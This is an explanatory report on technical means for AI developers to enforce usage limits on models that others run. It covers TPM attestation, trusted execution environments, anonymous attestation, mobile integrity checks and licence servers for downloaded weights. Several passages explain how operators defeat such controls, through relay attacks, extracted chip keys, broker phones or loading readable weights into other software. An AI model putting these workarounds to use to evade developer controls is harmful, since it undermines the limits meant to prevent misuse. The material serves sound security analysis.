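# How AI developers can enforce usage limits on systems that others run

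## How a developer can check a system it does not run

Companies that build AI models set usage limits, which are conditions on how the models may be used. A developer may sell only to certain customers, cap the number of requests, keep a model out of certain countries, set an end date, require that a safety filter stay on, or forbid purposes such as weapons design. How well a developer can enforce these limits depends largely on whose machines the model runs on.

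In a hosted service, the model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. Each customer request arrives with an account key. The developer's software reads the request, looks up the account, updates a usage count, and then answers or refuses. The developer may misjudge a request, but it sees every one and can refuse any of them.

Some customers, such as a bank with confidential records or an army whose network has no link to the internet, want the model on their own machines. The party that runs the model on machines it controls is the operator. The operator receives the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who can read the weights can run the model. Requests travel between the operator's staff and the operator's computers, so the developer cannot see or refuse them. Even if the contract's wording is the same as before, the developer will hear of a breach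 only if somebody reports it.

Three technical methods restore some of the developer's ability to check a system that someone else runs. The first is remote authentication, in which the operator's software contacts the developer's server and proves that it holds a credential, such as an account key. This establishes who is asking, but not whether the software is intact, because altered software can present the same valid credential.

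An install-time check looks for a valid licence when someone installs or starts the software, and stops the software if it finds none. However, the check runs on a machine the operator controls. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) traces the origins of trusted hardware to the same weakness in antivirus programs. It explains that software cannot effectively verify itself, and that malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch it off. An operator has at least that much control over its own computer, so it can switch off a licence check too.

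Attestation establishes what software a machine is running. A chip inside the machine signs a statement about the loaded software, using a key that the operator cannot read, and a remote party checks the signature. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell illustrates the need for this with a colleague who agrees to run a program in a protected environment and then reports that he has done so. The report is worthless, because the protected environment was only necessary if nobody could rely on the colleague's word. Bursell, who directs an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, also warns that people in computing use "attestation" loosely. Remote, hardware-based attestation is the kind that matters for usage limits.

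### One attestation from start to finish

The basic procedure is easiest to see in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small cryptographic chip on the motherboards of most business computers. Its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it a passive chip that only responds to commands from software. Newer server processors have their own circuitry for this but follow much the same procedure.

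It begins with hashing. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short number, in such a way that any change to the file changes the number and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The TPM keeps such numbers in special registers, and no command writes a chosen value into them. As Osborn and Challener describe it, software can only extend a register, which replaces the old value according to the rule

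`m_new = H(m_old || H(component))`

where `||` means joining two numbers end to end. Suppose a machine loads its firmware, then an operating system, then the program that serves the model. Starting from a fixed value m0, the register passes through

`m1 = H(m0 || H(firmware))`
`m2 = H(m1 || H(operating system))`
`m3 = H(m2 || H(model server))`

The final value, m3, is the machine's measurement, and it depends on all three components and their order. If the operator swaps in a model server without the usage counter, m3 changes, and the operator cannot feasibly get back to the approved value through further extensions.

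Each stage hashes the next one and extends the register with the result before starting it, so an altered program is recorded before it can run and interfere. No earlier code measures the first piece of code, so Osborn and Challener want it fully write-protected, since tampering with it would put every later measurement in doubt.

A single register may summarise thousands of measurements in one number, which does not show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, describes how to check this log for routers and similar equipment. The checking party recomputes the chain from the log, confirms that the result equals the signed value, and then compares the individual entries with a list of approved ones. The log needs no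 protection, because an altered log would not produce the signed value.

The verifier is a service, run by a person or company, that checks the machine by comparing the evidence with approved values. The verifier and the machine communicate as follows.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number n, called a nonce. An operator could otherwise record a good report, alter the software, and replay the recording for ever after.
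2. The protected software on the machine generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in its own memory. The chip signs the measurement m, the nonce n and the temporary public key together. Any later change to any of the three invalidates the signature, so altered software cannot edit the report on its way out.
3. The verifier follows the signature chain: the chip maker's root key certifies the key of this chip, sometimes through intermediate certificates, and the chip's key has signed the report. This step defeats a program that imitates a chip. Anyone can generate a key, but only the maker can certify one.
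4. The verifier confirms that n is the number it has just sent and looks for m on its approved list. A genuine chip will accurately report altered software, and this comparison is what catches it.
5. The verifier encrypts a secret to the temporary public key and sends it.

The last step stops an operator from passing off an altered machine as a clean one. An operator with one of each could forward the verifier's challenge from the altered machine to the clean one and return the clean machine's answer. The signature, nonce and measurement would all be correct. But the secret can be opened only with a private key inside the clean machine, so the altered machine cannot open it. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent the same attack by using two certificates with the same serial number to tie the key that signs reports to the key that identifies the device.

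All of this depends on the root of trust, the key and circuitry that the chip maker installed. No measurement covers them, so the verifier has to trust the maker. Anyone who extracts the key can forge evidence. Fedorkow and colleagues add that a thief who moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device may make the counterfeit indistinguishable from a genuine device. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer, working with a spy agency, from issuing valid attestations for a fake environment.

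Another limit is that the TPM workflow only assures an administrator that the software was authentic when the device started. Fedorkow and colleagues leave aside the harder problem of checking memory continuously while programs run. If somebody exploits a flaw in an approved program, the program keeps its approved measurement. Standards for continuous checking are still being developed. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) is part of a draft framework for continuous remote attestation that MITRE, an American research organisation, has released for public review.

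### Shielding a model while it runs

A TPM can record which software a machine started, but it does not hide the weights from an administrator who copies the machine's memory. On an ordinary computer, lower layers of software can read everything in the layers above them. The operating system can read any program, and the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, can read any of those virtual machines.

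A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes that power away. It is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's administrators, typically by encrypting the data everywhere except on the chip. Allen and colleagues define it by two properties, isolation and remote attestation. The developer needs attestation to tell a real TEE from a fake one, and isolation to keep the operator from observing the approved software as it runs.

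TEEs differ in how much software they protect. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single process. In a confidential virtual machine, the TEE protects the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This suits AI work because a model server depends on a lot of other software. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which for years were outside the protected area. NVIDIA's confidential mode for its H100 GPU became generally available in June 2024. Allen and colleagues report that the encrypted link between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all, so performance is no longer much of an objection. The evidence now has to cover both chips, and NVIDIA says attestation verifies a GPU before confidential computing begins. The designers of these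 environments had software attacks in mind, and an operator with physical access to the hardware has other ways to attack.

### Two routes for the evidence

The verifier can be a different party from the one that acts on its result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates three roles. The attester is the machine being checked, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party decides how to act on the result. For a usage limit, the operator's machine is the attester and the developer is the relying party. The developer is also the natural source of the approved measurements, since it built the software.

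Birkholz and colleagues name two routes by which evidence can reach the relying party. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which can have a verifier appraise it or run the verifier itself. In the passport model, the machine first sends its evidence to the verifier, obtains a signed certificate, and presents that certificate to any relying party that needs it.

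A machine can present the same passport to several relying parties, and none of them has to process each chip maker's evidence format. But the machine may have changed since the verifier issued the passport. A background check gives the relying party a fresh result tied to its own nonce, but it may also expose the raw evidence to that party.

One product uses both routes. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a service called Model Vault Encrypted, in which the AI company runs a model inside confidential virtual machines and the customer checks the deployment before sending any data. To enforce usage limits, the developer would instead check a system that someone else runs, but the same mechanics apply.

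On AMD hardware, the service uses a background check. A small proxy program on the customer's side sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence, verifies it against AMD's certificates and applies an approved policy. To check the GPU, the proxy uses an NVIDIA service that compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's signed reference values. On Intel hardware, the service uses passports. Each protected environment obtains a token from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's appraisal service, and the proxy checks Intel's signature. The tokens last only a few minutes. In both cases, the evidence covers more than the code, including whether debugging is enabled on the virtual machine or the GPU, which would let an outsider look in. If the values do not match the policy, the proxy refuses the connection.

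The choice of route changes whom the customer has to trust. With AMD hardware, NVIDIA is the only outside verifier, and it verifies only the GPU. With Intel hardware, Intel both makes the processor and judges the evidence from it. Intel offers proof that its appraisal service runs unmodified code, but the proof relies on Intel's own SGX technology, so it does little to reassure a customer who doubts Intel.

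Cohere acknowledges that attestation proves which code is running but does not prove that the code is trustworthy. Its answer is to publish the source and make the builds reproducible, so that outsiders can rebuild the software and get the same measurements. The same issue arises when a developer checks an operator's system. If the operator has to run a sealed program on its own servers that its administrators cannot inspect, it has good reason to ask what else the program does.

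Who sees the evidence also matters. Birkholz and colleagues note that attestation reveals a great deal about a device and potentially about its users, and that knowing a machine runs weak firmware helps an attacker target it. One remedy, direct anonymous attestation, lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group of approved devices without revealing which one it is. This protects privacy but undermines any limit that depends on knowing exactly who is asking.

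### Why evidence needs leverage

A failed attestation does not by itself stop an operator from using the model. If the operator already holds readable weights, the verifier may discover that the safety filter is missing, but the model will keep running without it. The finding might support a lawsuit. Verification shows whether the operator is keeping to a limit, but to enforce that limit the developer must also be able to withhold something the operator needs.

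Trusted hardware can sometimes withhold a key locally. A TPM can seal a key to a particular state of the machine, so that the key works only while the TPM's registers hold the approved values. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption works this way, so the disk stays locked if malware changes the startup code. The TPM applies a rule set in advance, without involving a remote party.

In the remote version, the developer makes the decision. Birkholz and colleagues include among their standard uses the protection of a machine-learning model inside devices that a manufacturer has sold, and they count the customer among the possible attackers. The device attests to the manufacturer's service, which releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only if the device passes. For large models on customers' servers, the obvious approach is to release a decryption key. A developer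 can also withhold access to an online service or refuse to renew a permission that expires after a set period.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that operators of confidential computing should cryptographically tie the decryption of sensitive data to attestation. The individual steps are well understood, but ANSSI finds that a complete solution takes deep expertise and that mature software combining attestation with the delivery of secrets is lacking. It also finds that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own.

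### Six kinds of limit

How much a developer can enforce depends on the kind of limit, because each kind requires the developer to check a different fact about the operator's machine or its user.

| Limit | What the developer needs to know | What attestation contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Which organisation, device or person is asking | A device key identifies the machine; a person still needs a login |
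| Where | The physical location of the machine | Nothing directly, since the same software has the same hash in every country |
| How much | A running total that the operator cannot turn back | Evidence that the approved counting program is loaded; the stored total needs its own protection |
| Until when | The time, from a clock the operator cannot set | A nonce, which dates a report by the developer's clock |
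| Which configuration | The software and settings in use | The measurement itself |
| What purpose | What the user intends and does with the output | Indirect signs only |

Configuration is the most natural thing to check this way, because a measurement records it. TPM conventions assign separate registers to code and settings, so a verifier can tell whether the program or a setting changed.

To limit who may use a system, a developer must check more than whether the hardware is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A developer likewise has to keep a list of particular devices or customers, because the chip maker's certificate does not supply one. Time limits are also hard to enforce. In many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the operator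 can set it, so an expiry date written into the software is weak unless the machine must also report to someone with a more trustworthy clock.

Purpose is the hardest to measure. Allen and colleagues describe automated decisions as a chain in which a person's intent leads to a program, which turns an input into an output. A trusted computer can certify that Output = Program(Input), but it can't certify the intent, which comes before anything the hardware handles. Suppose two people give a model the same server software and ask it to find the security flaws. One maintains the server and wants to repair it, while the other wants to break in. The inputs, programs and measurements are identical, and the outputs may be too. Improving the chip would not distinguish the two cases, because the difference lies in what each person does after the answer has left the machine.

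Developers therefore have to replace limits on what a model is used for with limits they can check. They can restrict the model to vetted organisations and check who is using it, or they can require a filter on requests and answers and check how the system is configured. Either limit can allow misuse or block legitimate use. For example, a vetted organisation can employ someone with bad intentions, and a filter strict enough to stop an intruder will often block someone repairing a server.

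## Attestation on personal computers, phones and web browsers

Attestation has its longest track record on consumer devices, where the operator is usually the owner. For more than twenty years, engineers and campaigners have argued about whether owners should be able to mislead a remote party about the software on their devices, and about how much that party learns about owners who can't.

### The trusted computing dispute

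In the early 2000s, the computer industry proposed building attestation into ordinary PCs. The hardware standard came from an alliance called the Trusted Computing Group. *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) lists its members as Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD. Microsoft planned matching Windows software, which it first called Palladium and later the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base.

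*Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, divided the plan into four features. The hardware would keep programs out of one another's memory, protect what the user typed and saw from spying programs, seal stored data so that only one program on one computer could read it, and support remote attestation. Schoen thought that all four could stop real attacks, but he objected that attestation did not distinguish a virus that alters a program from an owner who alters it on purpose.

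Schoen argued that owners benefit when outsiders can't be sure what software their computers run. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could still get in with another browser by setting it to identify itself as Microsoft's. Samba, a free program that imitates a Windows file server, could replace one because Windows PCs could not tell the two apart. If attestation were routine, banks could reject other browsers and Microsoft could block Samba. Publishers could refuse to send a file to any player that ignored their copying restrictions. Schoen also repeated an example from the programmer Lucky Green, in which a program fetches a list of banned documents and stops displaying them, even if the owner wants to read them.

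Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, had made similar objections earlier. Neowin's *MS Palladium protects IT vendors, not YOU* reports that he expected the technology to give the music business workable copy protection, help software companies lock in their customers and keep out new competitors. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing" because he expected software and media companies to control the machines instead of their owners.

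Defenders of trusted computing answered that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could switch the TPM off or decline a particular request. They also compared the technology with encryption, which people can use well or badly. Schoen replied that the choice would mean little once important services required attestation. An AI developer needs that same leverage over operators. I expect the argument that attestation is voluntary to be strongest where the operator can easily switch to another supplier.

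Schoen's remedy was a function called Owner Override, which Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had described in an early form. An owner physically present at the computer could tell it to sign an attestation for any software the owner named. A virus could not do this, so a bank would still learn about changes the owner had not made. A company that owned its office PCs would hold the override credentials and could still check what its employees ran.

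Owner Override disadvantages anyone who wants to trust a computer without trusting its owner. Schoen accepted that attestation could then no longer stop cheating in online games or control what an adversary's computer did with data. An AI developer that sends a model to a customer would have the same problem as the game company, because the customer could remove the usage counter and then sign a report that it was still running. Attestation is therefore useful for enforcing limits because of the property that Schoen called a design flaw.

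Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted the idea. Stanford CIS (2003) compared it with a legal alternative, which would leave attestation intact and regulate its misuse against competitors, but did not choose between the two. It noted that a company can easily disguise an anti-competitive demand as a security measure.

### How a chip can prove it is genuine without identifying itself

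Each TPM has its own permanent key. If the chip signed every attestation with that key, any two services could compare records and recognise the same computer. An early solution used a go-between to check the permanent key and certify a temporary one. But the go-between had to take part in every transaction, and it and the service could identify the computer by combining their records.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) introduced a scheme that does not rely on the go-between to keep information secret, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for the TPM.

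1. The chip joins a group. It picks a secret number f and sends an issuer, such as the chip maker, a commitment to f, which fixes the number without disclosing it. It also uses its permanent key to show that it is a genuine chip. The issuer signs the committed number, so the chip now holds a certificate for f, although the issuer has never seen f.
2. The chip proves membership. It can't simply show the certificate to a service, because the same certificate would identify it each time. Instead it gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the chip knows some f with a valid certificate and discloses nothing else. Fresh random numbers go into each proof, so no two look related. The proof also vouches for a temporary key, with which the chip signs its attestation reports.
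3. The chip supplies a pseudonym. It takes a base number B and computes

`N = B^f`

in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from N to f. The proof shows that the f in the pseudonym is the f in the certificate, so the chip can't invent a false one.

The choice of B determines which visits can be linked. If the chip picks B at random each time, it has a new pseudonym N on every visit, and the service can't connect two visits. If B is a hash of the service's name, the chip has the same N on every visit to that service and a different N everywhere else. Two services that compare their lists of pseudonyms can't feasibly tell which ones belong to the same chip.

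If someone extracts a chip's secret f and posts it online, services can still exclude that chip. For each attestation it receives, a service computes B^f with every published secret and rejects the request if any result equals N. This works even when B is random. An issuer can also refuse a new certificate to a chip whose permanent key is on a revocation list.

A thief who extracts f and keeps it secret is harder to catch, because nobody, not even the issuer, can tell from a signature which chip made it. A service that uses fixed pseudonyms may notice that one is used implausibly often and block it, but other services would have to detect the problem themselves.

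Brickell and colleagues proved their scheme secure under standard mathematical assumptions, but the chip relies on its host computer to do part of the work. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, showed how corrupt administrators could exploit this reliance to violate users' privacy.

### Why per-device limits conflict with anonymity

Suppose a developer wants to allow each computer 100 free requests a day. If B is random, the developer can't apply the limit, because 10,000 requests from one computer look the same as single requests from 10,000 computers. If B depends only on the developer's name, the developer can count each computer's requests, but it also accumulates a history of everything that computer has asked it.

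A compromise is to compute B from the developer's name and the date, so that the pseudonym changes at midnight. The developer can count up to 100 requests from a computer in a day but can't connect Monday's requests with Tuesday's, so it can't carry a ban into Tuesday or enforce a lifetime total. To enforce a limit with this kind of pseudonym, the developer has to be able to link a computer's requests over the whole period the limit covers.

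Similarly, if three companies resell access to the same model and each has its own pseudonym for a computer, the computer gets three allowances. To enforce a single allowance, the companies have to share a pseudonym, which also lets them combine their records of that computer.

### Google's attempt to bring attestation to the web

Four Google engineers proposed attestation for web pages in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to help websites detect fake engagement on social media, cheating in browser games, and bots that view advertisements. Sites already tried to do this through fingerprinting, which recognises visitors from the combined details of their devices, and the engineers hoped to replace it with a method that revealed less about visitors.

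A web page would ask an attester, typically the maker of the operating system, for a signed token valid for one particular request. The token would contain the attester's name, such as Google Play, and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. Wiser and colleagues had not decided whether to add the browser's name, or an indicator that would let a site limit requests from one physical device. They ruled out a unique device identifier that websites could read.

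They recognised that sites might use the tokens to shut out browsers or operating systems that the sites disliked. To prevent this, they considered a holdback. The platform would withhold attestation for a small percentage of pairings between a device and a website, behaving as if the device did not support it. Proponents later gave 5% or 10% as possible rates. A site that refused everyone without a token would then lose some genuine visitors, so it would have a reason to use the tokens only for statistics and for sparing people extra checks.

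But the holdback would also have made a firm usage limit impossible. At a holdback rate of 5%, a developer that refused all unattested requests would turn away about one in twenty honest customers with suitable devices. If it accepted unattested requests, an attacker could leave out the token and pass for one of those customers. Wiser and colleagues acknowledged that some critical uses needed attestation every time, and asked for other ideas.

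Critics repeated the objections of 2003. EFF warned that some websites would block anyone without an approved operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to get started. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* took a similar view. The Internet Architecture Board, or IAB (2023), which guides the design of internet standards, considered attestation valuable for services that restrict access on purpose, especially alongside a user login, but inappropriate as a barrier to services meant to be open to any compatible software. A paid AI service with named customers clearly restricts access on purpose.

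In November 2023, Google (2023) said that it had heard the feedback and that its Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google planned a narrower check for audio and video players embedded in Android apps, and had no plans to extend it to web browsers.

Websites still want to limit bots, and Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) sketches a way to do it without checking anyone's software. A website that already knows a user, such as a paying subscriber, issues an anonymous endorsement. The user's browser exchanges the endorsement at a second site for a credential with a hidden counter. On each visit, the second site checks that the counter is above a threshold and raises or lowers it, but cannot learn its value or link the visit to earlier ones.

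A hidden counter largely avoids the trade-off between counting use and keeping users anonymous that comes with fixed pseudonyms. However, the limit applies to each subscription or account, so a person with three subscriptions may get three allowances. The second site also doesn't learn which website vouched for a user, so it has to give every newcomer the same access as someone with the weakest endorsement it accepts. Mozilla presents the design as unfinished and says it needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

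### Play Integrity and App Attest in 2026

App developers can already use attestation on phones through Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest. Both help an app's server check that a request comes from the genuine app on a genuine device, but they divide the checking differently.

On Android, the app asks Google for a verdict and includes a hash of the request being protected. Google evaluates the device, and the app's server reads the verdict. On an iPhone, the app creates a key pair whose private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the processor. Apple checks the device once and certifies the key. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) explains that the phone then signs requests without contacting Apple. The table draws on that presentation, on Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* and on Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*.

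| What the app's server can check | Play Integrity | App Attest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The app | Whether Google Play recognises the app, and whether the user installed it from there | A hash of the app's identifier; from iOS 27, also its version and how the user's copy was distributed |
| The device | One or more labels for different levels of trust | A certificate chain that leads back to Apple |
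| Earlier use | Up to three stored yes-or-no values, which survive a factory reset | A key that lasts until the user reinstalls the app or restores the device |
| Unusual activity | A level for the number of verdicts the app requested on that device in the last hour | An approximate count of the app's keys on that device over 30 days |

Suppose a developer offers 50 free chatbot questions a day through an iPhone app. The user logs in and types a question. The server sends a random challenge, and the phone signs the question and the challenge together. Each signature includes a counter that goes up with every use of the key. The server checks the signature, confirms that the counter is higher than last time, looks up how many questions the account has asked today, and passes the question to the model or refuses. The model runs only on the developer's machines, so a refusal takes effect at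 once. Mozilla's code for Firefox on iPhones includes App Attest for a similar purpose, authentication to a proxy for language models.

The developer should count usage by account here, because the user can get a new key by reinstalling the app. On Android, Google's stored values help with people who open new accounts. A developer could set one to show that a phone has used up its free trial, and read it again after a factory reset. According to Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)*, all of a developer's apps share the same three values. Each value is only a yes or no, which allows eight combinations in total, so the developer still has to keep a running total on its own server.

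Attackers can get round both systems with a broker, a real phone that produces valid evidence for bots running elsewhere. The activity figures in the table are meant to expose such phones, but honest people who reinstall an app also raise Apple's count, and Apple advises developers not to block anyone on that figure alone. The checks also protect only access through the app. If the developer offers the same chatbot on an ordinary website, an attacker can use that instead.

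### Modified phones and alternative operating systems

The rules for Android became stricter in May 2025. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a phone with Android 13 or later now gets the standard device label only if its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked and the system is a certified image from the manufacturer. A phone with an alternative operating system will normally fail this test, even if that system is more secure than the one it replaced. A rooted phone, on which the owner has taken full administrative control, may still get the weakest label, which shows little more than that the check ran on a physical Android device. Play Integrity does not work without the Google Play Store and Google's background services.

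Google points out that Play Integrity does not block anyone, because each app developer decides what to do with a verdict. Still, Android Authority warned that people who root their phones or install another operating system might find that some apps suddenly stop working. Schoen predicted the same for PCs, with banks in the role that app developers have here.

People who haven't modified their devices can also lose access. The strongest label now requires a security update within the past year, and Google estimated that this would reduce the number of verdicts with that label by about 14.5%. A developer that requires the strongest label for an AI service would therefore exclude many people only because their phones are out of date.

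Apple has a comparable rule for Macs, which App Attest supports from macOS 27. Apple tells developers to trust a Mac's key only if the key's policy requires two standard protections, full security mode and System Integrity Protection, to be on. An owner who turns either off, perhaps to develop software, can fail the check.

Instead of refusing unverified phones, developers can limit their access or require a CAPTCHA first, as Google suggests. An AI developer could give these phones a smaller daily allowance and still keep automated abuse in check. Instead of relying on Google's verdicts, it could also use Android's underlying key attestation, which reports how the phone started up, and decide for itself which operating systems to accept.

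### What a verifier learns

A trust label reveals little about a phone's owner, because millions of phones receive the same one. A key that signs every request reveals more, because it links the requests into a history, and a login attaches a name to that history. Consent doesn't remove this privacy problem. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, a response to Intel's policy for its own trusted hardware, Schoen (2003) warned that such technology might disclose personal information even when owners had opted in.

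The company that provides the attestation may learn things that the app developer does not. Apple takes part when an app certifies a key, but not when the app signs each request. Google evaluates device signals on its own servers, although it says the 2025 changes reduced the number of signals it needs for a default verdict by about 90%.

In a data centre, the information is about an organisation and its equipment. An operator that uses NVIDIA's attestation service is subject to NVIDIA's terms, last updated in September (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA requires some personal information, such as a name and email address, to provide the product. For the attestation service, it collects the attestation data, information about how the service is used, and telemetry from its software.

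NVIDIA may also collect the customer's IP address and the keys and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. Its reasons include security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes, but sets no fixed period. In its earlier terms, NVIDIA (2025) said that it "will collect" the address and GPU identities. The current wording, "may also collect", allows NVIDIA to collect less but does not commit it to doing so.

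NVIDIA could use repeated checks to estimate how many GPUs an organisation is attesting, how often it checks each one and when a GPU moves to another network. An IP address also shows roughly where the machine is. An army, or a company that wants to keep the size of its AI operation private, may object to this even if NVIDIA never sees a prompt or an answer. NVIDIA offers software that stores its reference values and certificate records locally, which should reduce how many queries it receives. But the AI developer may still need the GPU's identity if its licence covers only particular machines.

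Although NVIDIA can obtain this evidence, its licence still requires commercial customers to keep records of their use during the subscription and for at least three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect these records, normally no more than once a year.

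## Licence checks in models that anyone can download

An app developer can act on a failed attestation because the phone needs an answer from the developer's server, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home, which was not possible with OpenAI's similar DALL-E. Stable Diffusion's licence still reserved a right to restrict use remotely.

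### A right to restrict use remotely

Stable Diffusion's licence belongs to a family called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Several of these let people use and share a model free of charge but forbid listed purposes, such as harassment or giving medical advice. BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote an early one for its language model BLOOM. In clause 7 of that licence, BigScience (2022) reserves the right to restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that violates the terms, to update the model electronically, and to modify its output through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, repeats the clause word for word.

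As the clause is worded, a developer can restrict use only after a violation, but could update the model of a customer who had kept to every term. In a review for the software company Sonar, a lawyer called this "in some ways the most radical clause in the license" and expected many companies to object to a third party's control over their running systems even more than to the ethical rules. The licence also leaves open what happens if a customer adds a feature and the developer's next update blocks it.

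Nobody appears to have built a mechanism to carry out the clause on downloaded copies. The licences describe no licence server, key or update program. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide by people behind the licences, cites clause 7 as an option but leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion and names no technical method. The developer can apply the clause to a hosted copy by closing an account. But a file of weights on someone's disk is only data, so it can't contact a server or install an update unless the program that loads it does so.

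Stability AI changed what its model could do by publishing a new version. Fortune (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made it harder to generate pictures of celebrities or sexual content. People who had the first version could keep using it. The licence for the new version, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), omits the right to update the model and the duty to run the latest version, but keeps the right to restrict use remotely. Other licences also keep that right, including the BigCode project's licence for its code-writing models and ccBitTorrent's *ccBT RAIL*, which covers a file-sharing program.

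### What open-weight licences do instead

Most developers who publish weights under a licence don't restrict how people use them. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). Of the nearly 650,000 models that had a licence, 61.5% used a conventional open-source licence and 12.1% used one with RAIL-type restrictions on use. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were in the restricted group, while Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen were not. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use.

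Any restrictions that remain depend on the user's compliance and the threat of a lawsuit. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking" and add that courts have not tested the restrictions. A code scanner may find that a product contains a licensed model but is less likely to detect what people do with the model.

A lawsuit would face basic difficulties. Sonar's reviewer doubted that copyright covers trained weights, and if it doesn't, a user might not need a licence. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, asked who could sue if BigScience published a model, another company improved it, and a stranger used the improved version to harass someone. He found it unclear whether the victim or BigScience could. Even so, he thought a credible legal threat deters people who can be found and held to account. Sonar's reviewer similarly expected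 the ban on medical advice to influence hospitals, which have compliance staff, and the ban on harassment to have no effect on serial harassers.

A developer can also control who downloads the weights. In a gated download, the user logs in, gives some personal details, accepts the licence, and receives the weights only after the developer or the hosting site approves the request. The developer then has a list of people who agreed to the terms, which would help in a lawsuit. But the check happens only once, and anyone who passes it can give the weights to someone who never applied.

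### How an install-time check works

Sellers of commercial software use product activation to keep checking licences after the download. Suppose a developer sells a design company a licence to run an image model on 20 workstations.

1. The company receives a licence key, which the developer's server links to its account and its limit of 20 machines.
2. On each workstation, the installer collects details such as the serial numbers of the disk and motherboard, and hashes them into a device fingerprint.
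3. The installer sends the key and the device fingerprint to the server. The server checks that the key is valid and that the company has not already activated 20 machines.
4. The server returns a licence file containing the company's name, the device fingerprint and an expiry date. The developer signs the file, so the company can't change the date.
5. Whenever the software starts, it checks the signature, recomputes the device fingerprint and compares the date with the computer's clock. This works without an internet connection.
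6. Before the file expires, the software contacts the server for a new one. If the developer has revoked the licence, the server refuses.
7. If the software can't reach the server, it may keep working for a grace period while it warns the user to reconnect.

The check works well for a company that wants to obey its licence. It stops employees from installing more copies than the licence allows by mistake and reminds the company to renew. But device fingerprints can cause trouble for honest customers, since a new motherboard may make a licensed computer look like a different one.

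### Choosing the length of a lease

A licence file that expires unless the developer's server renews it is a lease. With a 14-day lease, an honest user who loses their internet connection just after a renewal can keep working for 14 days, but so can a user whose licence the developer revokes just after a renewal. With a one-hour lease, both have to stop within an hour, and if the developer's server is down for two hours, every customer's software stops.

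A grace period doesn't avoid this trade-off, because the software can't distinguish a broken connection from one the user unplugged on purpose. Adding three days of grace to a 14-day lease gives the user up to 17 days in either case.

If the software renews a 14-day lease every day, an honest user who loses the connection always has at least 13 days left, whereas renewing only at expiry may leave them almost no time. The server can also use the daily contact to cancel a revoked lease, so a revoked user who stays online loses access within a day. Only a revoked user who disconnects the machine gets nearly the full 14 days, and someone determined to keep using the model will do that.

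The more often a machine renews its lease, the more the developer learns about the user. A machine that renews every 14 days contacts the server about 26 times a year, while one that renews every hour contacts it 8,760 times. Each contact discloses an IP address and shows that the machine is on. A machine on an isolated network can't renew a lease this way, so somebody has to bring it new licence files by hand.

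### Why the check fails once the weights are readable

These licence checks work only if the operator runs the developer's program. In ordinary software, the licence check and the useful functions are parts of the same program, so a pirate has to find the check and alter the program without breaking it. An AI model's value is mostly in its weights, and many free programs can run weights in common formats. An operator that can read the weights can load them into one of these programs and avoid the licence check, however short the lease is.

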